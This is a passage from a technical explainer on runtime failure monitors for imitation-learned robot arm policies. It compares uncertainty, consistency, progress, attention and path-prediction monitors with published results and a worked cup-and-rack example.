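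To make this harder, the builders should keep the live threshold fixed and prepare changes separately. They should note who added and approved each new recording, and limit how many come from any one day or person. Before a new threshold goes live, they can test it on a protected set of abnormal recordings, without running the arm, and reject it if the monitor catches fewer of them than before. The separate checks for hands and knives should not adapt at all.

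The builders also need to recalibrate with new rollouts whenever they retrain the policy, move a camera or change the feature network. Between such changes, they can review 100 randomly chosen permitted rollouts each month. If the true false-alarm rate were still 5%, ten or more alarms would occur in only about 3% of these reviews, so a count that high is a good reason to look for what has changed. A low count doesn't show that the threshold is still right, because a threshold that has become too high also produces few false alarms. The builders can check for that with the protected abnormal recordings.

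## Checking whether the policy is affected

The blue mat and the fallen rack both look unfamiliar, but if the policy can handle the mat, the arm's planned movements should stay much the same. A monitor can therefore check for signs that an unfamiliar scene disturbs the policy, and let the arm continue if it finds none. These signs can appear in the planned movements or in the activity inside the policy's network.

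### How widely the possible plans spread

Many policies build each action chunk from random noise, so they can produce different chunks from the same image. Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, uses this variation to measure uncertainty. In their tests, it drew between 30 and 256 chunks at every decision and compared where each would take the gripper.

The variance of those positions would be a poor measure, because a task often has several good solutions. If the cup arm can reach a cup from either side, half the chunks may go left and half right, and the variance is high although both plans would work. FIPER instead calculates the *action-chunk entropy* (ACE):

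1. Divide the space around the gripper into cells of a fixed size, based on how far the gripper moved in the calibration rollouts.
2. For each step $i$ of the chunk, find $p_{i,c}$, the share of chunks that put the gripper in cell $c$ at that step.
3. Calculate the entropy of each step and add up the $H$ steps:

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{c} p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

Suppose the monitor draws 32 chunks, and at one step half of them are 10 cm to the left of the cup and half are 10 cm to the right. The entropy is 1 bit and the variance is 100 cm². In another scene, the chunks are spread evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, each 1 cm wide. The entropy is now 4 bits and the variance is about 21 cm². The second scene is the more uncertain one, which matches the ranking by entropy but not the ranking by variance.

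Römer and colleagues treat each step separately because the number of cells for a whole chunk would grow exponentially with the chunk's length. The score therefore can't measure whether the steps within a chunk are consistent with each other.

### Requiring two alarms

FIPER pairs this score with a novelty score, random network distillation on the policy's own features. It adds up each score over a window of recent decisions, since policies can often cope with a brief disturbance. If $\eta_O$ and $\eta_A$ are the sums for observations and actions, and $\gamma_O$ and $\gamma_A$ are their thresholds, the monitor raises an alarm at time $t$ only if

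$$\eta_{O,t} > \gamma_{O,t} \quad\text{and}\quad \eta_{A,t} > \gamma_{A,t}$$

If conformal prediction limits each score's false-alarm rate to $\delta$, requiring both alarms keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below $\delta$, however strongly the scores are correlated.

The limit doesn't cover Römer and colleagues' main results, for which they set a threshold separately at each time step.

The pair's true false-alarm rate may be well below $\delta$, in which case the thresholds are stricter than necessary. Builders could avoid this by calibrating the pair directly. They would set provisional thresholds on separate data, divide each score by its threshold, and keep the lower of the two ratios at each decision. The rollout's single score would be the highest value that this lower ratio reaches.

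### Results in five environments

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They varied the sizes and target positions of blocks, the shape of the T-block in Push-T, the starting position and twist of a rope, and the starting pose of a chair. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes interrupted.

| Task | Test rollouts | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | Both required |
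|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 92% / 74% | 76% / 46% | 75% / 43% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 98% / 58% | 84% / 39% | 84% / 38% |
| Push-T | 300 | 80% / 69% | 99% / 57% | 98% / 56% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 20 | 77% / 33% | 100% / 36% | 100% / 30% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 98% / 39% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 7% |
| Average | | 89% / 55% | 92% / 44% | 92% / 35% |

Requiring both alarms to fire caught as many failures on average as entropy alone and interrupted fewer successes. However, about three-quarters of that improvement comes from the chair task, where it amounts to roughly four rollouts. Across the other four tasks, the share of successes interrupted fell only from about 45% to 42%. FIPER's advantage over the novelty score therefore seems to come mostly from the entropy score, with little from combining the two.

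The comparison is also slightly uneven because each method used the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same tests. The different settings explain how the pair caught every failure in the rope task when novelty alone caught 77%, which would be impossible with identical settings.

In the simulated tasks, the successes include both ordinary and altered scenes, so the table doesn't give a false-alarm rate for legal variations. The PATCH benchmark separates the two, and a FIPER-style monitor fired in 26% of its windows with irrelevant clutter.

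### How much a second score can help

As a hypothetical example of using two scores together, suppose a novelty score raises an alarm in 60% of legal cases and 95% of abnormal ones, and an uncertainty score raises one in 20% of legal cases and 85% of abnormal ones. If the scores are independent within each kind of case, both raise an alarm in 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of legal cases and 0.95 × 0.85 = 81% of abnormal ones.

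Real scores are usually correlated. If two alarms have rates $a$ and $b$, the share of cases in which both fire must satisfy

$$\max(0,\, a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

| Rule | Alarms in legal cases | Alarms in abnormal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 60% | 95% |
| Uncertainty alone | 20% | 85% |
| Both, if independent | 12% | 81% |
| Both, possible range | 0–20% | 80–85% |
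| Either, if independent | 68% | 99% |
| Either, possible range | 60–80% | 95–100% |

Requiring both scores to be high works best if they raise false alarms in different legal cases but catch the same abnormal ones. The monitor would then never stop for a legal variation and would still catch 85% of the abnormal cases. At worst, the uncertainty score's false alarms all occur in scenes that also look novel, so the novelty score removes none of them. These ranges count alarms at any time in a rollout, but FIPER requires both scores to be high at the same decision, which can lower all the rates for "both".

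Raising the uncertainty score's threshold would also reduce false alarms, and it is a simpler baseline for judging the pair. If the score is normally distributed with the same spread in legal and abnormal cases, a threshold that flags 12% of legal cases would catch about 76% of abnormal ones. The pair catches 81% if its scores are independent, so the second score is worth having here, but a strong correlation between them could remove the advantage.

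FIPER's two scores are probably quite strongly correlated, since the policy computes its movements from the same features that the novelty score uses. In Push-T, the scores interrupted 69% and 57% of successful runs when used separately. If they were independent, they would interrupt 39% when both had to raise an alarm, but the actual figure was 56%. The settings differed, so this is only a rough check.

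### Whether successive plans agree

A policy usually replans before its action chunk runs out, so the end of each chunk covers the same period as the start of the next. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether those overlapping parts agree. This check is meant to detect a policy that keeps changing its plan, for example by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

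Two individual chunks can differ by chance, so Sentinel draws a batch of chunks at each decision and measures the statistical distance $D$ between the overlapping parts of consecutive batches. It adds up these distances over the rollout:

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\text{batch}_i,\, \text{batch}_{i+1})$$

Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from the final totals of successful rollouts. This limits false alarms on similar rollouts, as using a peak score does.

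A running total makes small, repeated disagreements visible, but it also grows with time. Suppose the threshold is 0.30. A policy with a distance of 0.05 at every comparison exceeds it after seven comparisons. A policy with a distance of 0.02 exceeds it after 16, even if it is only moving slowly towards a cup in an unfamiliar place. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detected failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. Their own method has the same problem on the chair task, which lasts at most 22 decisions, because its windows of 25 and 50 decisions cover the whole attempt.

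Plans can also change for a good reason. In the cup example, the arm's batch of plans contains both routes before it commits to a side and only one afterwards. Römer and colleagues attribute the low detection rate of Sentinel's consistency score in their tests to such changes. With a sliding window instead of the running total, the score detected 52% of failures on average and 9% in the sorting task, and it interrupted 17% of successful runs.

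Agia and colleagues expected some failures to involve no disagreement, such as when an arm steadily carries an object to the wrong place, so Sentinel also sends the camera video to a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. The model they used, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay is acceptable if the arm has stalled, but too long if it is about to release a cup over a fallen rack.

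Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does. Agia and colleagues report that it detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either check alone. The two checks target different failures, so requiring both to raise an alarm would have missed many failures. The false-alarm limit, however, applies only to the consistency check.

### Reading progress from the policy's network

Sentinel's second check needs a separate model to judge progress, but the policy's own network may already contain that information. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on π0.5, a large policy that follows written instructions. It trains a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, to estimate the fraction of a rollout that remains. The estimate $\hat\tau$ should start near 1 and fall to 0.

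Their monitor compares this estimate with the time remaining in a typical rollout. If $\bar{T}$ is the usual duration, the score is

$$V(t) = \hat\tau_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\right)$$

Suppose the cup arm usually needs 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half the task should remain, so an estimate that 0.8 of it remains gives a score of 0.3. If the threshold is 0.25, the monitor raises an alarm because the arm is behind schedule.

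A slow but successful rollout can trigger the same alarm. In a 28-second attempt, a perfectly accurate probe would give an estimate of 0.29 after 20 seconds. A typical rollout would have finished by then, so the score would also be 0.29. Builders would have to calibrate on slow successes or accept some false alarms.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the progress monitor in simulation with noise, altered colours, blur and hidden parts of the image, starting each change partway through a rollout. When they withheld two kinds of change at a time from the other monitors' training, the progress monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 for whole rollouts, compared with 0.89 for the better of two networks from the SAFE study. On new tasks, the SAFE network did better, with 0.92 compared with 0.85 for the progress monitor.

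Every altered rollout appears to count as a positive in these figures, whether or not the policy completed the task. An alarm on a colour change that the policy handled would then count as correct. The test therefore measures detection of image changes better than it measures effects on the policy.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to change the policy's behaviour by editing its internal progress signal, but failed. A network can contain information that doesn't influence the robot's movements in the way a builder might expect.

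### What the policy attends to

A network's *attention* determines how much weight it gives to different parts of its input. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, use attention to check whether a policy is working with the objects in its instruction. They first weight the attention by its influence on the predicted movement, then divide it among the objects in the picture. If $a_p$ is the attention on image patch $p$ and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch covered by object $o$, the object's share is

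$$s_o = \sum_p a_p\, c_{p,o}$$

The monitor groups these shares by role: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. For "put the cup in the rack", the cup and rack might have shares of 0.30 and 0.20, for a total of 0.50. If a kettle has the largest share among the remaining objects, at 0.15, it is the strongest competing object.

OGAM compares how these roles change over time with how they changed in one successful rollout. It can stretch parts of either recording to allow for differences in speed, but it keeps the parts in order. One measure increases if the attention departs from the reference sequence. Another stays high if the full sequence never appears, as when an arm stalls while reaching. The monitor stops the arm if either measure exceeds its limit for three seconds.

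This could work for harmless scene changes, because a mat that receives little of the policy's attention would barely alter the shares, however much of the image it covers. But Darwish and colleagues varied only the instructions and kept the objects' positions fixed, so their results don't test this. With reworded instructions for familiar tasks, OGAM stopped 87–100% of the failed runs and 3–5% of the successful ones across four policies. It typically stopped runs 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second limit.

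They set the limits from successful rollouts alone, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. They don't claim to guarantee that rate, because they also used those rollouts to estimate normal behaviour. The main tests used exact object outlines from the simulator, but a real robot would need another program to find them.

*Sparse internal features* might allow a more specific check. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set, and people can sometimes work out what a pattern represents. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, Swann and colleagues found patterns that correlate with basic robot movements. They explored using these patterns to steer policies, not to raise alarms.

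A monitor could record which patterns normally appear at each stage and raise an alarm when one is missing. For the cup arm, the ideal pattern would appear when the arm is above an upright rack and disappear when the rack has fallen. But the policy may not have learned such a pattern, because every rack in its demonstrations was upright.

### Learning from failed rollouts

A builder with recordings of failures can train a monitor to predict failure directly. The small networks in the SAFE study are trained this way, and Darwish and colleagues note that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also requires labelled successes and failures. The monitor can learn that certain unfamiliar scenes are harmless if the recordings include successes in such scenes.

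Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) collected suitable data in *VLA-Scope* using OpenVLA, another policy that follows written instructions. They ran 200 simulated rollouts for each of seven kinds of change. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for altered object layouts to 77.5% for altered camera views. Of the 1,400 rollouts, 751 succeeded, and a perfect novelty detector would have interrupted all of these unnecessarily.

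Their monitor first identifies the kind of change from the opening image and instruction. It then predicts failure from that category, statistics about the movements so far, and an average of the policy's internal activity. The category alone gave an AUROC of 0.67 after 60 movements, compared with 0.85 for the full monitor. Tracking how the policy behaves in a particular scene therefore improves failure prediction a lot over knowing only the kind of change.

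After 60 movements, the monitor's score was above its threshold in 71% of the rollouts that went on to fail and 12.5% of those that went on to succeed. But a running robot would stop at the first alarm, and within those 60 movements the score exceeded the threshold at least once in 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes. Calibrating the threshold on each rollout's peak score would account for these repeated chances of a false alarm, but would also miss more failures.

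The first stage can cause misses too. In normal use, the monitor calculates a failure risk only if it classifies the opening scene as unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues found that this rule excluded 216 of the 1,400 rollouts, including 45 that later failed.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) uses a simpler monitor, a linear probe trained on one layer of OpenVLA. Covering part of each camera image with a black rectangle lowered the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed rollouts, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. However, the training and test rollouts used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the score may be high partly because the probe was trained on similar situations.

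The same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout with unaltered images. The researchers set its threshold at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, which limits warnings per step but not per rollout. They also counted the warnings on the rollouts used to set that threshold, so the rate on new rollouts could differ. Some warnings may have been correct, since the policy often fails even with unaltered images.

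In Mahato and Ren's tests, OpenVLA completed all 100 rollouts with altered colours but only 57 of 100 with unaltered images. It is hard to see why a colour shift would help so much, so someone should repeat the test before treating it as evidence that OpenVLA copes with new colours. The rollouts with altered colours also can't show whether the probe would detect failures, because none of them failed.

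### Failure data and new kinds of change

Monitors trained on failures can do well on the kinds of failure in their training data, but builders also need to know how they perform on other kinds.

| Method | Needs failed rollouts? | Evidence on new kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | No | Caught 92% of failures and interrupted 35% of successes, in altered and ordinary scenes together |
| Sentinel | No | Caught over 97% of failures, none of which it needed for fitting |
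| Task progress | No | AUROC of 0.96 for detecting new image changes |
| OGAM | No | New wordings only, with the objects in fixed positions |
| SAFE networks | Yes | AUROC of 0.89 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test of new image changes |
| VLA-Scope | Yes | None, because training included all seven kinds of change |
| OpenVLA probe | Yes | AUROC fell from 0.972 with covered images to 0.689 with shifted ones |

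The rows come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. VLA-Scope was tested on tasks left out of its training, which is useful evidence, but its results don't show how it would treat an eighth kind of change. For the cup arm, an example could be training on failures with glass cups and then encountering an oily one.

### When the policy is confident and wrong

Suppose someone knocks over the rack while the arm is carrying a cup. The rack was in the same place in every demonstration, so all 32 sampled chunks would have the arm release the cup where the rack used to stand. The chunks fall in the same cell at every step, so the entropy is zero. The next batch matches the previous one, so Sentinel's consistency check raises no alarm either.

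The blue mat also leaves the entropy at zero, because the policy can handle it. The novelty scores, 0.47 for the mat and 0.36 for the rack, both exceed the threshold of 0.30, but neither scene exceeds the entropy threshold. Adding the entropy score therefore removes both the false alarm for the mat and the correct alarm for the rack, so FIPER would let the arm continue across the mat but would also let it drop the cup.

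Policies sometimes reach for the wrong object or location. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in an instruction without changing the scene, and π0.5 still reached for the original fruit in all ten rollouts. When they instead swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, it grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 rollouts. In most of the other 15, it reached for the old location, though some may have been failed grasps of the right fruit. The movements remained purposeful, so low uncertainty would have been poor evidence that the policy was right.

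Darwish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave OpenVLA 24 feasible instructions from outside its usual benchmark. It completed none of them, and in 17 cases it performed a task from its training instead. Zhu and colleagues also describe arms that begin the lifting or carrying motion after failing to grasp the object.

These experiments didn't measure action-chunk entropy, so they don't show how often FIPER would miss such errors. Mahato and Ren tested a related score, which gives some indication. They slightly shifted the input image several times and measured how much OpenVLA's movements varied. This variation detected approaching failure no better than guessing (AUROC 0.496), even though the probe found a strong signal in the policy's internal activity during the same kind of rollout.

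Other monitors could catch some confident mistakes. OGAM might detect that the policy attends to a kettle when the instruction names a cup. It would be less likely to detect a fallen rack if the policy attends to the rack as usual. The progress monitor might detect that the task has stalled, but perhaps only after the cup has fallen. It would also have difficulty detecting a wrong object, because the probe it uses gave almost the same estimates when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction. Estimates from a probe trained on a deeper layer did change, but that probe was much less accurate at estimating ordinary progress.

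Builders can look for confident mistakes without letting the arm touch anything. They can hold the arm still at several points along its usual path, stage an abnormal scene, and have the policy compute action chunks. If the entropy stays below its threshold throughout in 12 of 20 scenes, a monitor that requires both the entropy and novelty alarms will catch at most eight of the 20, however good its novelty score is.

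## Checking where, how long and in what way the scene has changed

When the cup policy releases a cup over a fallen rack, its planned movements look normal, but the camera image shows the rack on its side. A monitor can therefore examine the change in the scene itself. A new object matters more if it is in the arm's path, stays in place, or affects something the task needs at that moment.

### Predicting the image along the arm's path

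PATCH, the monitor that Zhou, Qiu and colleagues compared with four others in their benchmark, works on the view from a fixed camera above the table. It processes every image in five steps:

1. Divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid and turn each patch into 128 features. A small network predicts those features from the last four views of the table, the wrist camera's images, and the robot's joint readings and actions. It gives each feature a mean $\mu_c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c$. If $z_c$ is the feature's actual value, the patch's error is $e = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{c} -\log \mathcal{N}(z_c;\, \mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2)$.
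2. Ignore errors below the 99.5th percentile of those in the training data, and scale the excess to a value $\psi$ between 0 and 1.
3. Discount the robot's own motion. Projecting the arm, the gripper and their planned sweep into the image gives each patch a value $S$, which is close to 1 where the robot itself explains the change.
4. Keep only the region the gripper will cross. Convert the current action chunk into a path for the gripper, project it into the image and widen it. $P$ is 1 inside this corridor and 0 outside. The remaining evidence is $R = P\,\psi\,(1-S)$.
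5. Require persistence. Keep a running average, $\bar{R}_t = \lambda \bar{R}_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) R_t$, and raise an alarm only after the evidence stays high for several images in a row.

The network learns from normal rollouts alone, so the builders don't need recordings of obstructions.

Suppose somebody puts a jug between the cup and the rack. Its patches have $\psi = 0.9$, $S = 0.2$ and $P = 1$, so $R = 0.72$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and an illustrative limit of 0.40, the running average passes the limit after eight images, or 0.27 seconds at 30 images per second. If a sleeve crosses the same patches for five images, the average reaches only 0.29. A jug in the far corner of the table, where $P = 0$, would never add evidence.

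Wherever the error is high, PATCH stores the predicted features instead of the observed ones. If the network started from each new image, it would soon predict the jug as part of the scene. PATCH makes this substitution across the whole image, so a rack that falls while the arm is reaching for the cup should still produce a high error when the corridor extends to it.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues also tested PATCH in a deployment with a new mat, extra clutter, and a sheet of foam paper as the obstruction. PATCH let the arm continue despite the mat and clutter, and raised an alarm only after the foam paper had stayed in the path. They say the mat and clutter were harmless because they lay outside the corridor. That is plausible for the clutter, but a mat usually lies under the arm's path. A likelier reason is that the network predicts each patch as its previous features plus a small change, so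 anything already on the table when the monitor starts becomes part of the prediction.

If so, PATCH might miss a rack that fell before the attempt began, or stop for a permitted mat laid across the path during the attempt. Builders should test both cases before relying on such a monitor.

### What each step contributes

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues added the steps one or two at a time and measured the share of benchmark windows that triggered an alarm. Only the windows with persistent obstructions should trigger one.

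| Version | Clean | Irrelevant change | Transient obstruction | Persistent obstruction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in any patch | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% | 80% |
| With the corridor | 5% | 4% | 91% | 97% | 83% |
| With the corridor and prediction | 5% | 5% | 31% | 94% | 90% |
| With motion filtering and accumulation as well (full PATCH) | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% | 96% |

The corridor removes two-thirds of the false alarms on irrelevant changes. It hardly helps with transient obstructions, because a towel crossing the arm's path is inside the corridor. Prediction brings those false alarms down from 91% to 31%, and the last two steps, motion filtering and accumulation, bring them down to 7%. These two steps were added together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. Accumulation seems more likely to explain the improvement for a hand that comes and goes.

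Prediction also depends on good features. With features from ResNet, an older vision network, the version in the third row raised alarms for 42% of transient obstructions and caught only 84% of persistent ones.

### Stopping, clearing the path and starting again

In the robot trials, an alarm made the arm hold its position and grip. A simple program then chose whether the same arm, the other arm or a person should remove the obstruction. The policy resumed once the monitor indicated that the path was clear. The trials included 20 disturbances per monitor, and the table adds response times and completed tasks to the counts given earlier.

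| Monitor | Time per decision | Blockages signalled | Clearances recognised | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER-style | 4 ms | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Vision-language model (GPT-4o) | 2,850 ms | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| PATCH | 18 ms | 18 | 18 | 17 |

PATCH completed far more tasks because it usually detected when the arm could continue. An alarm that never clears is as disruptive as a false alarm, since the arm stays stopped beside an empty table until a person restarts it.

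The vision-language model's delay also made it a poor emergency stop. These policies make 30 movements per second, so an arm that kept moving would carry out about 85 of the 100 movements in its chunk before the answer arrived. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues report that the model could answer after contact had already happened, and that it needed prompts written for the accidents the researchers expected.

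One demonstration of PATCH closely resembles the cup example. Somebody knocked the rack down while one arm was holding a cup, and PATCH raised an alarm at the rack. That arm kept hold of the cup while the other arm stood the rack up again, and the policy continued.

The method assumes fixed cameras whose positions relative to the robot are known. If a camera one metre above the table tilts by two degrees, the projected corridor moves by about 3.5 cm. The researchers also list large changes of viewpoint, heavy occlusion and mobile robots as limits. The monitor scores only the view from above, so it could miss an object that the arm hides from that camera.

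### Matching the scene to a moment in the demonstrations

FIDeL, the monitor in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, doesn't need the arm's planned path. It uses the optimal-transport matching of image patches described earlier, and repeats it for every stored moment $t$ of the demonstrations:

$$W_t = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{p,q} M_t(p,q)\,\gamma(p,q)$$

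$M_t(p,q)$ is the difference between stored patch $p$ and new patch $q$, and $\gamma(p,q)$ is how much of $p$ the method assigns to $q$. The score is the smallest $W_t$ over all stored moments, so a rollout gets no penalty for being slow. This avoids one cause of false alarms described earlier.

Suppose the demonstrations show a cup in the left patch and bare table in the right one, and the new image shows the reverse. Comparing patches in the same place might give an average difference of 6, while matching cup with cup and table with table might give an average of 1. This tolerance for movement is useful when the cup stands a hand's width outside its usual area. However, a rack that has slid off its marks may also score low, and the paper acknowledges that the method can be less sensitive to misplaced objects. The method can also miss steps done in the wrong order, such as button presses,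 because each image looks familiar by itself.

FIDeL uses conformal prediction to give each patch its own limit at each stage of the task, with wider limits where the demonstrations varied more. It raises an alarm when more than a user-chosen percentage of patches exceed their limits. In the earlier example with 196 patches, the blue mat covered 98 of them and the fallen rack ten. If all those patches exceed their limits and the user chooses 10%, the monitor raises an alarm for the mat but not for the rack. FIDeL lets users mask unimportant regions, but the builders can't mask the table if they also need to detect knives on it.

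Before any filtering, FIDeL ranked anomalous images above normal ones somewhat better than logpZO did. Its AUROC was 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on the soldering task, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for logpZO. These figures count harmless anomalies as positives, so they don't measure how well the scores pick out failures.

### Using a vision-language model to dismiss alarms

FIDeL uses Qwen 2.5, a vision-language model, to distinguish harmless changes from failures. After an alarm, the model receives a written description of the task, the current image, a demonstration image from the best-matching moment, and a heatmap of the unusual patches. It is prompted to identify what has changed and classify the change as benign or as a failure. For the blue mat, it would compare a demonstration image of bare wood with a current image of blue cloth, and the heatmap would highlight the cloth.

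On the soldering task, the detector's true-negative rate fell by 23 percentage points when benign anomalies counted as normal, and the filter restored part of that loss. The FIDeL paper reports a true-positive rate of 85.8% and a true-negative rate of 74.8% with the filter, apparently for the same task. At these rates, the monitor still flagged about a quarter of the images it should have passed and missed about one in seven that showed a failure. In one plotted soldering rollout, the filter removed false alarms but also a few correct ones.

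A filter like this can only withdraw alarms, so it can't catch a failure that the detector missed. In the kitchen example with the threshold calibrated on normal cases, 1,000 attempts produced 159 false alarms and 19 correct ones. Suppose the model dismisses 85% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. About 24 false and 17 correct alarms remain, so two in five are real instead of one in nine, but about two more of the 20 abnormal cases are missed.

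The same researchers later tested FIDeL on four BotFails tasks in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, with much weaker results. On average, it caught 54% of the failure steps and passed 65% of the normal ones. On the table-setting task, it flagged every failure step but also 97% of the normal steps. The averages use very loose thresholds, with nominal false-alarm rates of 80% to 95% per rollout, so they are weak evidence of how a sensibly calibrated version would perform. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, averaged only 0.59 for FIDeL's score and was 0.50 for sorting groceries.

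### Checking the relations between objects

*Robot-WATCHDOG* follows the centre point of each object in the task. Its better-performing score compares an object's path with the closest demonstrated path and checks whether pairs of objects move together as they usually do. On the same four tasks, with the same loose thresholds, this score caught 80% of the failure steps and accepted 88% of the normal ones. A vision-language model finds the objects once before the attempt begins, which takes about seven seconds, and tracking and scoring then take about 30 milliseconds per image.

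The blue mat isn't among the tracked objects, so it shouldn't affect the score unless it confuses the tracker. But if a rack tips over on the spot, its centre point may barely move. The paper lists orientation as something centre points can't capture.

Some relations matter only at certain stages of a task. The cup's position relative to the rack is unimportant while the gripper is still reaching, but crucial when the gripper releases the cup. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) therefore suppresses alarms about relations that don't matter yet.

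They collect 12 successful demonstrations per task and have a vision-language model list the relevant objects. A second, smaller vision-language model then compares short clips and ranks in which one each pair of objects matters more, and which one is further along in the task. The researchers use these rankings to train two extra outputs of the policy, one for each pair's importance $r_k$ and one for progress. While the robot runs, a separate network turns the three-dimensional points of each pair into features, and random network distillation gives them a novelty score $s_k$. The monitor raises an alarm if, for any pair,

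$$r_k > 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad s_k > \theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is that pair's threshold. No vision-language model has to run during the attempt.

Schneider and colleagues tested RAFAIL on 178 real rollouts, 135 of which failed. The tasks were placing an object in a bowl, standing up a fallen cup, and pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl. The researchers varied the objects' positions and put unrelated objects in the background.

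| Version | Failures detected | Successes interrupted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFAIL | 58.5% | 11.6% | 73.4% |
| Without the importance condition | 85.9% | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Novelty score multiplied by importance | 37.8% | 0% | 68.9% |
| Whole scene instead of pairs | 40.7% | 53.5% | 43.6% |

The importance condition prevented false alarms in 25 rollouts but also suppressed correct alarms in 37, which is worthwhile only where missed failures do little harm. Its effect also varied by task. In pouring, it prevented no false alarms and reduced the share of detected failures from 92% to 81%. In placing an object in a bowl, the task most like the cup and the rack, RAFAIL interrupted none of the 13 successes but detected only a third of the failures.

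RAFAIL still did better overall than the other monitors tested. The best of the others, action-chunk entropy, had a balanced accuracy of 65.2%. FIPER detected at most about 10% of the failures.

The importance estimates come from the policy's own network, which learned them from successful demonstrations, so they might also be wrong in a scene that confuses the policy. According to Schneider and colleagues, RAFAIL can also miss small position errors, objects that aren't on its list, contact forces that don't show in the shapes, and failures of the tracking program.

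### Replacing an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one

Sometimes the scene is permitted but the policy can't handle it. *Adapting by Analogy* offers a way to continue without new demonstrations. When the features of the current image differ too much from the training data, it takes these steps:

1. From each demonstration, take the frame in which the arm's pose is closest to its present pose.
2. Ask an expert which objects correspond, for example "match pencils with pens". A program outlines those objects and ranks the frames by how well the outlines overlap with those in the current image.
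3. Have the policy plan from the best-ranked frames. If the plans fall into different groups, ask the expert for more detail, such as which edges to align.
4. Average the features of the best frames and feed them to the policy in place of the features of the real image.

In one experiment, the researchers spread a black cloth over the table. A policy that swept rubbish still succeeded about 80% of the time. Another policy, which put pens and markers in a mug, failed every time, so the cloth was a legal variation but not a benign one for that policy. With the expert's help, the same policy succeeded in 90% of attempts. With unfamiliar objects, such as a battery or a wooden block, the method raised success by 76 percentage points on both tasks. Each condition had ten rollouts.

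The expert had to answer several questions per attempt, averaging 3.8 for crumpled paper, which was in the training data. *Adapting by Analogy* also assumes that some demonstration contains a suitable movement and that the scene's geometry hasn't changed.

The last step would be dangerous in an abnormal scene, because it removes whatever is unfamiliar from the policy's input, including a knife or a hand. The ranking also always produces a best match, so if the rack has fallen, the policy could receive the features of an upright rack and release the cup where that rack stood. Builders should use this method only after separate checks confirm that the scene is permitted.

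### Cases that these monitors can get wrong

These monitors may miss a hazard outside the gripper's path. PATCH's corridor follows the gripper, but the arm's elbow moves too. A person's hand beside the elbow could lie outside the corridor, or in a region where the monitor discounts changes as the robot's own motion. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem because it labels every change outside the corridor as one where the robot should continue. RAFAIL and Robot-WATCHDOG don't track hands unless someone adds them to the list of objects. FIDeL compares the whole image, but a small hand may cover too few patches to raise an alarm.

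A gripper can pinch a finger within a tenth of a second, which is three images at 30 per second. In the jug example, PATCH needed eight images to raise an alarm. Lowering the limit from 0.40 to 0.19 would allow an alarm after three, but then the passing sleeve would also trigger one. Contact also happens at the gripper, where PATCH discounts changes most. A separate limit on force or joint effort that stops the arm immediately avoids this trade-off.

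Because the language model is slow, the arm should hold still while it waits for an answer. At 2.85 seconds each, the 178 alarms in the kitchen example would add only about eight and a half minutes to 1,000 attempts. But the mat stays in view, so the alarm would return with the next image. The monitor can store the answer for the mat, provided it discards that answer when the heatmap changes. Otherwise, it would also treat a knife laid on the mat as harmless.

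A language model might describe the fallen rack as a rack on a table and wrongly call it harmless, particularly if the task description doesn't say that the rack must stand upright. Including the written rules in the prompt should help. The builders can estimate the remaining risk by showing the model staged pictures of abnormal scenes. Even if it calls none of 40 independent pictures harmless, its true error rate could be about 7%.

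### The cup and the rack under a combined monitor

The cup arm's builders could combine these methods and give each one limited authority:

- Fixed checks look for people within reach, forbidden objects, a displaced or tilted rack, a dirty lens and excessive force. Any of them stops the arm, and no other part of the monitor can overrule them.
- A path check like PATCH holds the arm while an obstruction stays in the corridor.
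- A novelty score also holds the arm, but a vision-language model may dismiss this alarm after comparing the scene with the written rules.
- An uncertainty score calls for help if the policy's plans diverge in a permitted scene. A low value never cancels another alarm.

The table follows the three original cases, with the invented novelty scores from before and a limit of 0.30.

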